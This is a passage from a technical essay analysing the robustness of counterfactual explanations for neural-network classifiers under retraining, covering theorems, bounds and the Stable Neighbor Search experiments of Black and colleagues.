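| 2.0, 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| 3.0, 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.48 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 0.6, 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.48 | 3.46 | 2.1 |

Raising her income to 3.0 takes a change of 2.4, six times the change needed to reach 1.0, and leaves her exactly as close to a boundary. Changing her savings by 2.4 instead puts her 1.48 from the nearest boundary, about 21 times as far. The two changes of 2.4 are the same size, but they give different logits. The gradient norm is $\sqrt2$ throughout the V, and dividing the logit by it gives the distance to the nearest boundary in every row.

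Black and colleagues proved a general version (Theorem 1) for networks with one hidden layer, $F(x)=\mathrm{sign}\{w_1^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(W_0x)\}$. If the perpendicular projections of a point $x$ onto the lines or planes containing $H_1$ and $H_2$ fall on the boundaries themselves, then some point $x'$ is at least as far from $H_1$ as $x$ is, but lies on $H_2$.

The proof constructs $x'$ by taking a tiny step $\eta$ directly away from $H_1$ and then going straight to $H_2$. In the example, starting at $(2.0,0.6)$ with $\eta=0.1$ puts $x'$ at about $(2.62,0.12)$, where the distance to $H_1$ has risen from 0.78 to 0.88 and the distance to $H_2$ is zero.

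This works because the arms of the V are perpendicular, so walking to $H_2$ does not use up any of the distance gained from $H_1$. The theorem in the main text does not mention this condition, but the appendix proof assumes it. If the perpendiculars to the two boundaries meet at an acute angle $\theta$, the walk to $H_2$ leads partly back towards $H_1$, and the initial step has to make up for it:

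$$\eta\ \ge\ d(x,H_2)\,\frac{\cos\theta}{\sin^2\theta}$$

Black and colleagues give a slightly stricter condition that uses the length of $x$ instead of $d(x,H_2)$. At 60° the step must be two thirds of the distance to $H_2$, and at 10° it must be about 33 times that distance. A step that long may go past the end of $H_2$, since each straight piece of a ReLU network's boundary can end where a neuron switches on or off.

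The conclusion still holds without right angles for the network in the theorem, which has no constant terms. Its boundary pieces therefore extend from the origin without end, and $H_2$ contains points arbitrarily far from $H_1$ unless both lie in the same plane. Most trained networks have constant terms, so their boundary pieces can be short. Every point on $H_2$ may then be closer to $H_1$ than $x$ is, in which case $x'$ does not exist.

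Lemma 1 is the converse: if no such $x'$ exists, then $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the same boundary. Black and colleagues conclude that cost is a universally good guide to the distance from a boundary only in linear models. The word "universally" matters because the theorem establishes that a bad distant point exists, but not that a search for counterfactuals is likely to return one. How often distance is a poor guide to consistency in practice is an empirical question.

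### Regressing invalidation on cost

Black and colleagues trained a base network on each of six tabular datasets and generated counterfactuals with five methods. They measured how often these counterfactuals were invalid for networks retrained with a new seed or with one training example removed. For each dataset, they fitted a straight line predicting a counterfactual's invalidation rate from its distance to the original input. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in invalidation rates that the line explains.

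| Dataset | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 0.17 |
| Seizure | 0.06 |
| German Credit | 0.05 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.05 |
| Cardiotocography (fetal heart recordings) | 0.02 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.01 |

So it is hard to predict from a counterfactual's cost alone whether it will stay valid. The averages for individual methods agree with this. On the Taiwanese data, for instance, new seeds invalidated 24% of the counterfactuals from one method, whose average cost was 0.75, and 72% of those from another, whose average cost was 2.65.

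The regression pools different applicants, so it is much weaker evidence about why cost predicts so little. In a linear model, one person might be 0.2 from the boundary and another 3.0. If each gets a counterfactual 0.1 past the boundary, the costs are 0.3 and 3.1, but any parallel shift of the boundary invalidates both counterfactuals or neither. Most of the variation in cost here reflects where people start, so $R^2$ could be close to zero even in a model with only one boundary. The regression does not test the theorem by Rawal and colleagues, which compares two counterfactuals for the same person.

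Pooling the methods causes a similar problem. Greater distance could improve consistency within every method, but the combined data could still show no trend because the methods search in such different places. The methods also contribute unequal numbers of counterfactuals, because they often failed to find one. On the Taiwanese data, the autoencoder method succeeded for only 14% of inputs, compared with 100% for several others.

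A linear fit can also miss a strong relationship. Suppose distances are spread evenly, the closest 2% of counterfactuals fail on every new model, and the rest always survive. Distance then determines the outcome completely, but $R^2$ is only 0.06. Something like this is plausible, since the invalidation rate can't fall below zero and extra distance doesn't help once a counterfactual survives on every model. A better test would move each person's counterfactual outward in small steps along a fixed direction and record the invalidation rate at each step. In a linear model the rate should keep falling or level off, while in a deep network it could rise again near another boundary.

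### Why consistent counterfactuals still tend to cost more

The minimum-cost counterfactual is still unreliable. Its margin is close to zero, so it fails on about half of the new models if retraining is as likely to lower the logit there as to raise it. A much lower failure rate requires a larger margin, which the applicant can get only by going beyond the minimum-cost approved point.

Black and colleagues accept that greater-than-minimal cost "appears to be necessary for stability". Their own method, which looks for high-confidence points in smooth regions, raised the average cost of counterfactuals on the German credit data from 1.02 to 3.03. Some extra cost is unavoidable whenever the new model rejects the old minimum-cost point, because the lowest-cost point that both models accept cannot cost less than the lowest-cost point that the old model accepts.

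## How local smoothness limits the change in a decision

A counterfactual fails after retraining when its logit drops by at least its margin. Let $x$ be a counterfactual that the base model approves, so that its margin $m=f(x)$ is positive, and let $f'$ be the changed model's logit. The changed model still approves $x$ exactly when

$$f(x)-f'(x)<m$$

A counterfactual with a logit margin of 2 remains valid if a changed model raises its logit or lowers it by less than 2. Its invalidation rate is therefore the share of changed models that lower the logit by 2 or more.

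This condition does not depend on the local Lipschitz constant $K$, so two counterfactuals with the same margin survive the same drops, even if one lies on a steep slope and the other on a plateau. $K$ can be useful only for predicting the size of the drop, which the lender doesn't know when it gives the advice.

### Bounding the drop without smoothness

The overall rate at which two models disagree does not reliably indicate how far the output drops at a single point. Kostrzewa and Zięba compared eight kinds of model change. On average, small random perturbations of the weights changed 0.95% of test predictions, a different architecture changed 4.7%, and retraining on a random resample of the training data changed 4.9%. Two kinds of change with similar disagreement rates could still invalidate different counterfactuals.

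Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, bound the change at every input at once. They use Bayesian networks, which keep a probability distribution over the weights and average the predictions. If $p_1$ is the averaged probability of the desired class before an update and $p_2$ the probability after it, then

$$p_2\ \ge\ p_1-2\sqrt{\tfrac12 D}$$

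where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old weight distributions, a measure of difference that is zero when they are identical. In one test on breast cancer data, the update added 1% of the training data and $D$ was about 0.00033. The counterfactual started at a probability of 0.9977, so the bound guaranteed at least 0.972. The actual figure was 0.9981.

This guarantee needs no Lipschitz constant, because a small change in the weight distribution can't move any averaged probability far, however steep the network is. But it only works for small changes. At a starting probability of 0.9977, the guarantee stops ruling out a refusal once $D$ reaches about 0.12, and the lender can't compute $D$ until after the update. The probabilistic guarantee of Hamman and colleagues does depend on the local Lipschitz constant.

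### Carrying agreement over from a nearby point

Smoothness is useful if the lender has reason to think that the two models nearly agree at some point $a$, called the anchor, close to the counterfactual. The anchor might be the record of a past borrower who repaid, included in both training sets.

Suppose the logits differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at the anchor, which lies at distance $r$ from $x$. Let $K$ and $K'$ be the local Lipschitz constants of the base and changed models on a neighbourhood that contains both points. Moving from $x$ to $a$ changes the base model's logit by at most $Kr$. Switching models at $a$ adds at most $\varepsilon$, and moving back to $x$ in the changed model adds at most $K'r$. Hence

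$$|f(x)-f'(x)|\ \le\ \varepsilon+(K+K')\,r$$

If the margin is 2, $\varepsilon=0.3$, $r=0.4$ and $K=K'=1.5$, the logit changes by at most $0.3+3\times0.4=1.5$, so the counterfactual survives. If $K=K'=4$ instead, the limit is $0.3+8\times0.4=3.5$, which exceeds the margin, so survival is no longer guaranteed. The counterfactual may still survive, because a change of 3.5 requires the base logit to rise at the maximum rate from $a$ to $x$ while the changed logit falls at the maximum rate.

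The lender cannot measure $K'$ yet because it belongs to a model that does not exist. With $K=1.5$ in the example, the guarantee holds only if $K'$ stays below 2.75. Since $K$ puts no limit on $K'$, the lender has to make the plausible but unproven assumption that a network with the same architecture, data and training settings will be about as smooth near $x$ as the current one.

In fact the bound doesn't need $K$ at all, because the lender can simply run the base model on the anchor:

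$$f'(x)\ \ge\ f(a)-\varepsilon-K'r$$

If $f(a)=2.2$ and $K'=4$, the new logit is at least $2.2-0.3-1.6=0.3$, so the counterfactual remains valid, which the first bound did not guarantee. The base model's smoothness matters here only as evidence about the changed model's smoothness.

Neither bound accounts for similarity between the two models' gradients. The difference $f-f'$ has its own Lipschitz constant, which is at most $K+K'$ but can be far smaller. If both models have the gradient $(4,0)$ throughout the neighbourhood, their difference is constant, and the logit at $x$ changes by no more than the 0.3 at the anchor. The change in the logit can grow away from the anchor only if the gradients differ, and a small $K+K'$ just limits how much they can differ.

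### Where the anchors could come from

*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) gives a closely related bound for a surrogate trained on counterfactuals obtained by querying a lender's model. Suppose the surrogate gives the same probability as the original model at every counterfactual, and every point on the original decision boundary lies within $\delta$ of a counterfactual. By the paper's corollary for locally Lipschitz models, the two probabilities then differ by at most $(\gamma+\gamma')\delta$ anywhere on that boundary, where $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ are the models' Lipschitz constants. This is the anchor bound with $\varepsilon=0$, measured on probabilities instead of logits.

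On the boundary, the corollary guarantees only that the surrogate's probability stays near one half. The two models may still decide differently, because the margin there is zero and any drop reverses the decision. Dissanayake and Dutta also varied the smoothness of the original model by changing the strength of its regularisation, and found that smoother models were easier to copy. This fits the bound, though stronger regularisation may also make a model simpler in other ways.

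Someone copying a model can choose the anchors and train the surrogate to match the original there, but someone retraining a model has no such control. Training pushes every model towards a positive logit for a borrower who repaid, but one seed may produce a logit of 3 and another a logit of 5. The logits don't have to match, as long as none is too low. If every retrained model gives the anchor a logit of at least 3 and has $K'$ no greater than 1.5 around it, they all approve every point within a distance of 2.

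Finding an anchor that close is harder. With 20 independent standard normal features, the nearest of 5,000 past applicants is typically more than 3 away. Even with $K=K'=1.5$, the first bound then allows the logit to change by more than 9. Correlations between features bring real applicants closer together, but the bound is probably more useful for explaining why smoothness could help than for certifying a particular counterfactual.

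There is some evidence that anchoring works. The RobX method tests whether the base model's output is stable around a candidate counterfactual, and moves candidates that fail towards a nearby approved training point that passes. In tests by Kostrzewa and Zięba, its counterfactuals remained valid at least 99.4% of the time for every dataset and every kind of model change. However, its stricter setting also produced the most distant counterfactuals on every dataset, so distance may explain part of the result.

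### When a gentle slope makes things worse

Despite its advantages, a small $K$ can let the decision boundary move further when the logit changes, because it limits how steep the logit can be. A shallow slope makes the boundary move more, just as rising water covers more of a gentle beach than of a cliff. If the logit drops by $\varepsilon$, the boundary moves by about $\varepsilon/g$, where $g$ is the logit's slope at the boundary. A drop of 0.3 therefore moves the boundary by about 0.15 where the slope is 2 and 0.6 where the slope is 0.5.

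Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derived the exact version for a network in the middle of training. Let $R$ be the distance from an input to its nearest boundary point $\hat x$. As the weights $\theta$ change over time,

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{\nabla_\theta f(\hat x)\cdot\theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x f(\hat x)\|}$$

The numerator is the rate at which training changes the logit at $\hat x$. To keep its logit at zero, a boundary point must move far enough for the slope to cancel that change, so it moves farther where the slope is gentler.

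They computed these speeds for two partly trained image classifiers during one step of adversarial training, which is meant to push the boundary away from the training images. Among images already close to the boundary, the step moved the boundary even closer to 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other, so one update can evidently hurt some inputs while helping others.

The formula describes infinitesimal changes, but a retrained model can differ by much more. The nearest boundary point may even vanish. For example, if the logit in an approved region never exceeds 0.2, lowering it by 0.3 throughout removes the region.

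This seems to contradict the anchor bound, but the two arguments hold different things fixed. The table shows three counterfactuals in linear models after a uniform drop of 0.3:

| Slope | Distance past the boundary | Margin | Boundary moves by | Still approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.60 | No |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | Yes |

At a distance of 0.4, the steeper model is safer because it gives the counterfactual a larger margin. At a margin of 0.8, the counterfactuals survive under both slopes, each with a logit of 0.5 left.

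A gentler slope helps when the whole function shifts sideways. Suppose wages rise generally, and the new model learns the old rule with every income threshold raised by half a standard deviation. The boundary then moves by 0.5 along the income axis, whatever the function's slope. If the counterfactuals in the table lie past the boundary in income, this shift invalidates the two at 0.4 but not the one at 1.6.

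A small $K$ therefore helps when the margin is fixed, but not when the distance from the boundary is fixed. The applicant with the gentler slope had to go four times as far past the boundary to get the same margin. A search that only minimised $K$ could settle on a plateau barely above zero, where a slight drop would invalidate the counterfactual. Black and colleagues avoid this by searching for high confidence as well as a small $K$.

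### Averaged gradients as a stand-in for the boundary

Black and colleagues justify that search with a theorem (Theorem 2) about distributional influence, which is the average gradient over a chosen set of points:

$$\chi(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_x}\big[\nabla f(z)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_x$ is a distribution of points associated with $x$. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the influence measure to identify which neurons inside an image classifier matter most to its output. For input features, it includes several familiar attribution methods as special cases, as *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) notes. If $\mathcal{D}_x$ contains only $x$, the influence is the gradient used in saliency. If $\mathcal{D}_x$ is uniform along the line from a baseline to $x$, the influence is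 integrated gradients before the final multiplication by the feature differences.

Black and colleagues use the line from the all-zeros input to the point being explained. For the point $(3,1)$ in the original toy network, the gradient is $(0,0)$ for the first quarter of the line, $(1,1)$ from there to two thirds of the way, and $(0,1)$ for the rest. The average gradient along the line is $(0.42,0.75)$.

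They chose influence because a ReLU network's gradient at $x$ is perpendicular to the decision boundary if the boundary crosses the linear region containing $x$. A large change in the gradient would then suggest that the boundary has turned. If no boundary crosses the region, the gradient is perpendicular only to the extension of a nearby boundary piece, and the piece itself may end before it gets near $x$. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) shows that the gradient at $x$ approximates the perpendicular of the closest boundary piece if the gradient hardly changes within a neighbourhood of $x$ that reaches that piece. This is a condition on curvature, which a small $K$ does not ensure.

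Even a perfect perpendicular gives only the boundary's direction, not its position. In the earlier toy example, lowering only the network's constant invalidated the counterfactual just beyond $(0.75,0.75)$. That change does not alter any gradient of the logit, so the influence on the logit also stays the same.

### The theorem's premises

Theorem 2 writes the network as $f(x)=w^\top h(x)+b$, where $h(x)$ is the output of the last hidden layer and $w$ holds the weights of the top layer. The lender retrains only the top layer and moves its weights by at most $\Delta$, so that $\|w-w'\|\le\Delta$. If $h$ is $K$-Lipschitz on the points in $\mathcal{D}_x$, then according to the theorem

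$$\|\chi(x;w)-\chi(x;w')\|\ \le\ K\big[\sigma'\,\|w-\lambda w'\|+C\big],\qquad C=\tfrac12\big(\|w\|+\tfrac12\Delta\big)$$

The factor $\sigma'$ is the slope $p(1-p)$ of the sigmoid at $x$ in the base model, and $\lambda$ is the changed model's slope divided by the base model's. The proof takes gradients of the probability instead of the logit, so the formula depends on confidence, with $\sigma'$ shrinking as confidence grows.

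Retraining only the top layer is a much milder change than the ones Black and colleagues test. A new seed changes every layer, and so does retraining from scratch without one training example. If $h$ really does stay fixed, there is also a more direct way to protect the counterfactual. Ignoring any change in $b$, the logit changes by $(w'-w)^\top h(x)$, so

$$|f(x)-f'(x)|\ \le\ \Delta\,\|h(x)\|$$

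With $\Delta=0.2$ and $\|h(x)\|=3$, the logit moves by at most 0.6, so a decision with a margin above 0.6 cannot change. No better bound is possible from $\Delta$ alone, because some choice of $w'$ lowers the logit by exactly 0.6. The lender can compute $\|h(x)\|$ by running the network once, without knowing $K$.

The condition on $h$ needs to be slightly stronger, because a Lipschitz constant on a line only limits how fast $h$ changes along that line. For example, the single hidden neuron $h(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(5x_2+1)$ equals 1 everywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, so $K=0$ and the theorem implies no change in influence. But its gradient there is $(0,5)$, so changing $w$ changes the influence of $x_2$. The proof works if $K$ is the Lipschitz constant on a neighbourhood around the line, which limits the gradient in every direction.

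### A bound that never reaches zero

A useful bound on the effect of retraining should shrink to zero as the change in the weights does. If $w'=w$, then $\Delta=0$ and $\lambda=1$, so the first term in the brackets disappears. The second does not, and the bound becomes

$$K\,C=\tfrac12K\|w\|$$

With $K=1.5$ and $\|w\|=2$, it allows the influence to change by 1.5 when nothing has happened to the model.

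The leftover comes from a step that replaces the sigmoid's slope at each point on the line with its slope at $x$. The proof allows an error of up to 0.25 for each model and adds the two errors, although they cancel when the models are identical.

The term $KC$ is a valid bound by itself. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so the base model's influence has a norm of at most $\tfrac14K\|w\|$ and the changed model's at most $\tfrac14K(\|w\|+\Delta)$. Two vectors can differ by no more than the sum of their norms, which here is exactly $KC$. This argument uses only limits on the size of each vector and never compares the two models, so the bound holds even if the influence reverses direction completely.

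The term containing the confidence is therefore unnecessary, because the bound holds without it. Suppose $\Delta=0.2$ in the example and, for simplicity, $\lambda=1$. Then $KC=1.575$. The theorem's bound is at most 1.650 at the decision boundary and 1.578 at 99% confidence, so greater confidence only brings it closer to $KC$, which is already a valid bound. Confidence still affects consistency through the margin condition.

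The theorem can be converted into a statement about decisions, because multiplying the average gradient along a line by the line itself gives the change in output from one end to the other. Writing $p$ and $p'$ for the two models' probabilities,

$$|p(x)-p'(x)|\ \le\ |p(0)-p'(0)|+\|x\|\,\|\chi(x;w)-\chi(x;w')\|$$

This is an anchor bound with the all-zeros input as the anchor, but inserting the theorem's limit rarely gives a useful result. In the example with $K=1.5$ and $\|w\|=2$, the limit allows the probability of a counterfactual at distance 1 from the origin to change by up to 1.5, but probabilities only range from 0 to 1.

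A guarantee requires $\tfrac12K\|w\|\|x\|$ to be smaller than $p(x)-\tfrac12$, which is at most $f(x)/4$. The logit then changes by less than $f(x)/2$ between the origin and $x$, so the base model must approve the all-zeros input. With standardised features, that input is an applicant who is average on every feature. The theorem therefore can't certify any counterfactual for a lender who refuses the average applicant.

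### What survives of the theorem

A better bound follows from the same premises if one measures influence on the logit. Only $w$ changes, so the gradient at each point changes by at most $K\Delta$, and so does the average:

$$\|\chi(x;w)-\chi(x;w')\|\ \le\ K\Delta$$

With $K=1.5$ and $\Delta=0.2$, this gives 0.3, and it falls to zero when the weights stay the same. It also improves the anchor bound, because $f-f'$ now has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K\Delta$. In the earlier example with $\varepsilon=0.3$ and $r=0.4$, the logit at the counterfactual changes by at most $0.3+0.3\times0.4=0.42$. A small $K$ helps keep the models close at the counterfactual when they agree at the anchor, and the bound doesn't require a Lipschitz constant for the changed model.

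Extending this to all layers requires a different measure of sensitivity. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) bound the average change in the input gradient by the distance the weights move, multiplied by that gradient's sensitivity to the weights. Like $K\Delta$, their bound is zero when the weights don't change.

They also argue that a smoother base model changes less during fine-tuning. When a lender fine-tunes a smooth model on slightly shifted data, the loss starts out low because small shifts in the inputs barely affect the output, so training needs to change the weights only slightly. Their bound on this change grows with the base model's Lipschitz constant and the size of the data shift, and shrinks with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. But the proof assumes that training on a given dataset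 always ends at the same unique minimum, so it doesn't cover new random seeds, which matter because they lead the same training procedure to different networks.

Black and colleagues state that Theorem 2 does not directly bound invalidation and covers changes only to the top layer. In an early version of their paper, they nevertheless listed it as proof that counterfactuals in smooth neighbourhoods are more consistent under small changes in training. In the published version, they narrowed the claim to changes in the last layer of weights and wrote that this "suggests" stability under other changes. The narrower claim is still too strong, because the theorem limits an averaged gradient, and a counterfactual can fail while that gradient stays the same.

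Read literally, Theorem 2 is a loose result about the consistency of an attribution. It gives a reason to try looking for counterfactuals where $K$ is small, and the $K\Delta$ version strengthens that reason for changes to the top layer. For networks retrained from a new seed, the argument for this search depends on experiments.

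## Stable Neighbor Search: looking for confident, smooth regions

Black and colleagues built Stable Neighbor Search (SNS) to find counterfactuals that survive retraining. SNS takes a counterfactual from another method and moves it, within a fixed distance, to a point where the network should be more confident and smoother. It leaves the network unchanged. In *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift*, Meyer, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead train the classifier together with the generator of its counterfactuals, so that they can guarantee the counterfactuals survive small model updates.

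### The steps of the search

Let $p(x)$ again be the probability of the desired class. The search has five steps:

1. Find a starting counterfactual $x_0$ with any other method, and choose a radius $\delta$.
2. Run the network at ten points on the straight line from the all-zeros input to the current candidate $x'$, and add up the ten probabilities.
3. Move $x'$ a short way in the direction that raises this sum fastest.
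4. If $x'$ is now more than $\delta$ away from $x_0$, pull it back to that distance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Black and colleagues did so 200 times.

The sum approximates an integral, so SNS maximises the average probability along the line:

$$A(x')=\int_0^1 p(tx')\,dt$$

The direction of each move is the gradient of $A$:

$$\nabla A(x')=\int_0^1 t\,p(1-p)\,\nabla f(tx')\,dt$$

where $p$ stands for $p(tx')$. This is a weighted average of the logit's gradients along the line. The weights are largest near the candidate and where the network is undecided.

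None of these steps computes a local Lipschitz constant, because Black and colleagues replaced the one in their original objective with quantities that are easier to optimise.

### The original objective

They first set out to maximise

$$p(x')-K(x')$$

over candidates within $\delta$ of $x_0$ that keep the desired class. Here $K(x')$ is the local Lipschitz constant of the probability on the line from the all-zeros input to $x'$. Theorem 2 used the constant of the last hidden layer, but retraining can change any layer, so they switched to the whole network. They then replaced $K(x')$ with the largest gradient norm on the line.

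The subtraction compares a probability with a probability per unit of distance. Measuring every feature in units half as large doubles all distances and halves $K$, while $p$ stays the same. The choice of units can therefore change which candidate is selected.

Lowering a gradient norm in small steps requires second derivatives, which Black and colleagues considered too computationally demanding. In a ReLU network, second derivatives would also provide little information about smoothness. The logit's gradient is constant within each linear region, so a small step there changes the probability's gradient only through the factor $p(1-p)$, which depends on confidence. The logit's steepness changes only when the line crosses into another region. Even with unlimited computing power, a step-by-step search on the original objective would therefore mostly respond to confidence.

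### Measuring the slope in one direction

The first substitution replaces the gradient norm with the slope along the line, which needs only first derivatives. The slope in one direction can't exceed the slope in the steepest direction, so

$$\|\nabla p(tx')\|\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\|x'\|}\left|\frac{d}{dt}\,p(tx')\right|$$

Black and colleagues put the right-hand side into the objective, then dropped both the factor $1/\|x'\|$ and the absolute value. This left

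$$p(x')-\max_{0\le t\le 1}\frac{d}{dt}\,p(tx')$$

The inequality proves that the gradient is large when the slope along the line is large, but we need to know that the gradient is small, and a small slope doesn't prove that. For example, suppose the logit is $f(x_1,x_2)=3+10x_2$ and the candidate is at $(1,0)$. The probability is 95% everywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to the candidate, so the slope along the line is zero. Yet the gradient norm of the logit is 10, and the applicant reaches the decision boundary if her savings $x_2$ fall by 0.3.

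Removing the absolute value causes a different problem. Black and colleagues justify it by noting that the sigmoid's derivative is never negative. That is true of the derivative with respect to the logit, but the derivative with respect to $t$ is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p(tx')=p(1-p)\,\nabla f(tx')^\top x'$$

and the last product is negative wherever the logit falls along the line. The step is valid only if the logit never falls. Suppose the network gives the all-zeros input a probability of 0.9, and the probability falls steadily to 0.55 at the candidate. The slope is −0.35 throughout. With the absolute value, the candidate scores $0.55-0.35=0.20$. Without it, the score is $0.55+0.35=0.90$, so the decline towards the boundary counts in the candidate's favour.

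The length $\|x'\|$ matters too. Black and colleagues treat it as an irrelevant constant, but it changes as the candidate moves. Dropping it even removes the incentive to find confident points. The average slope between $t=0$ and $t=1$ is $p(x')-p(0)$, and the largest slope can't be below the average. Hence

$$p(x')-\max_t\frac{d}{dt}\,p(tx')\ \le\ p(x')-\big[p(x')-p(0)\big]=p(0)$$

No candidate can score higher than the probability of the all-zeros input, and a candidate reaches this maximum if the probability rises straight toward it from that input. Candidates with 51% and 99% confidence can therefore tie. If the score included the factor $1/\|x'\|$, its upper limit would rise with confidence for any candidate more than one unit from the all-zeros input.

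### Replacing the slope with an average

The second substitution restores the incentive for confidence. Black and colleagues reasoned that when the probability follows a smooth, flat curve along the line, the area under the curve is large, so they replaced the slope term with this area, $A(x')$. They then dropped the separate term $p(x')$ as redundant, because raising the area also tends to raise the probability at the end of the line. Their final definition of SNS also omits the explicit requirement that the candidate keep the desired class.

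A large area doesn't imply a gentle slope. Compare two candidates whose probabilities both rise from 0.1 at the all-zeros input to 0.9 at the candidate:

| Path of the probability | Area | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise along the whole line | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Rise within the first tenth, then flat | 0.86 | 8 |

SNS ranks the early jump first, although its steepest slope is ten times as large. This may be the better choice in practice, because the anchor bounds depend on smoothness close to the counterfactual. The candidate is at the end of a long plateau of confident approvals, far from the steep part. The area might therefore be a better guide to consistency than the maximum slope it replaced, but the derivation doesn't show this.

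The area can also be largest at a candidate past the most confident point. In the network with the V-shaped boundary, suppose the applicant's savings stay at 0.6 and only her income can rise. Her logit peaks at 1.1, or 75% confidence, when her income is 2.0. The area keeps growing until her income is about 2.7, where the logit has fallen to 0.4 and the network's confidence to 60%. Her distance from the nearest boundary has also shrunk, from 0.78 to 0.28. A larger share of the line to this candidate lies in the approved region, which outweighs the decline at the end. Keeping $p(x')$ in the objective would have put the best income at 2.0, so the term was not redundant here.

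### The choice of the all-zeros input

Every line in SNS starts at the all-zeros input, a convention borrowed from integrated gradients. What that input represents depends on how the data was prepared. Black and colleagues standardised the German Credit and Seizure features, so zero is each feature's average. They scaled the HELOC, Taiwanese Credit and Cardiotocography features to lie between 0 and 1, so zero is each feature's lowest value. In the Warfarin data, the all-zeros input is a patient of average age, height and weight who belongs to no racial category and has no genotype.

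If an engineer shifts the zero point of each feature and adjusts the network's constants to keep every decision the same, SNS may still return a different counterfactual. In the V-shaped example, moving the zero point to an income of 2 and savings of 2 changes the best income from 2.7 back to 2.0 on the old scale. The average along the line therefore depends on the zero point as well as the candidate's surroundings, unlike a local Lipschitz constant on a ball.

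Categorical features cause a practical difficulty for SNS. Engineers usually encode a category such as housing status as a set of columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. The steps of SNS can leave fractions in several of these columns, such as 0.4 for homeowner, which an applicant can't act on. Pulling the candidate back into the ball doesn't remove these fractions.

### The experiment

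Black and colleagues tested SNS in the same experiment as their cost regression, on six tabular datasets. The base networks had one to three hidden layers. For each dataset, 100 changed networks were trained with new random seeds, and another 100 started from the base network's initial weights but were each trained without one randomly chosen example. The GPU calculations were deterministic, so they added no other randomness.

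SNS started from the results of three methods. Two minimise the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ distance from the original input. The third, projected gradient descent (PGD), comes from research on adversarial examples. It searches for a point of the desired class inside a small ball around the original input and enlarges the ball until it finds one. The other two comparison methods try to stay near the data. One adds a term for this to its loss, and the other is the autoencoder method of Pawelczyk and colleagues. Black and colleagues replaced its variational autoencoder with an ordinary one so that the same input always had the same representation.

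The table gives invalidation rates and average $\ell_2$ costs before and after SNS. The last column gives the autoencoder method's invalidation rate under new seeds, with its cost in brackets.

| Dataset | Start | New seeds | One example removed | Cost | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Minimum $\ell_2$ | 0.61 → 0.00 | 0.55 → 0.00 | 0.11 → 1.71 | 0.15 (1.35) |
| German Credit | Minimum $\ell_2$ | 0.56 → 0.06 | 0.36 → 0.00 | 4.49 → 6.23 | 0.35 (7.15) |
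| Taiwanese Credit | PGD | 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.04 → 0.00 | 0.75 → 2.78 | 0.20 (4.24) |
| Seizure | PGD | 0.94 → 0.16 | 0.94 → 0.04 | 1.36 → 3.60 | 0.11 (13.66) |

SNS lowered the invalidation rate for every starting point on every dataset. Its highest rate was 0.16 under new seeds and 0.04 with one example removed. On Cardiotocography and Warfarin, no rate exceeded 0.02.

The starting invalidation rate of 0.94 on the Seizure data is surprisingly high, because random movements of the boundary would invalidate only about half of such borderline counterfactuals. The rate was this high even when the only change was the loss of one training example out of 7,950. Nearly all the changed networks must have given most of these points the same label, which differed from the base network's. PGD had probably found quirks of the base network that the others did not share.

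The autoencoder method did slightly better than SNS on Seizure under new seeds, with a rate of 0.11 against 0.16 from the PGD start and 0.13 from the minimum $\ell_2$ start. These gaps are small compared with the standard deviations of 0.17 for the autoencoder method and 0.08 for SNS. The autoencoder method's counterfactuals were also almost four times as far from the original inputs as those SNS found from the PGD start. On German Credit, the autoencoder method found counterfactuals for only 38% of the inputs, so its results there cover a different group of applicants.

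Each dataset had only one base network. The 100 retrained networks show how well that network's counterfactuals survive, but not how much the result would vary with another base network. For this reason, Kostrzewa and Zięba treat the base network as the unit of replication and train five per dataset. They did not test SNS, but on their wine data the survival rate of Wachter-style counterfactuals had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points across base networks. The large improvements on HELOC and Seizure are unlikely to be due to this kind of variation. Hamman and colleagues also ran SNS independently on five datasets, where at least 96% of its counterfactuals survived retraining on average.

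### How the radius sets the cost

The radius $\delta$ limits the distance between an input and its counterfactual, but SNS doesn't otherwise try to keep that distance small. Black and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.8 times the radius of the largest ball that PGD had used on the dataset. For HELOC, this gives $\delta = 0.8\times2.10=1.68$.

On HELOC, SNS started from the minimum $\ell_2$ counterfactuals and raised their average cost from 0.11 to 1.71. By the triangle inequality, it must have moved them by at least 1.60 on average, which is 95% of the permitted distance. On Cardiotocography, the average move was at least 0.15 out of a possible 0.16. The search seems to have run to the edge of the ball on these datasets, so the reported cost largely reflects the chosen radius.

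For an applicant, a move of this size is substantial. The average $\ell_1$ distance on HELOC was 0.43 before SNS and 7.18 after. Each feature ranges from 0 to 1, so a distance of 7.18 is equivalent to moving about seven of the 40 encoded features across their entire ranges. Since the invalidation rate on HELOC was 0.00 from all three starts, a smaller radius might have given nearly the same consistency with a smaller move. Measuring the invalidation rate at several radii would show how much of the added distance was necessary.

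### Smoothness or confidence?

Added distance alone can't explain the results. On German Credit, SNS counterfactuals initialized with PGD were closer to the original inputs than the minimum $\ell_2$ counterfactuals, yet their invalidation rate under new seeds was 0.12, compared with 0.56 for the minimum $\ell_2$ ones.

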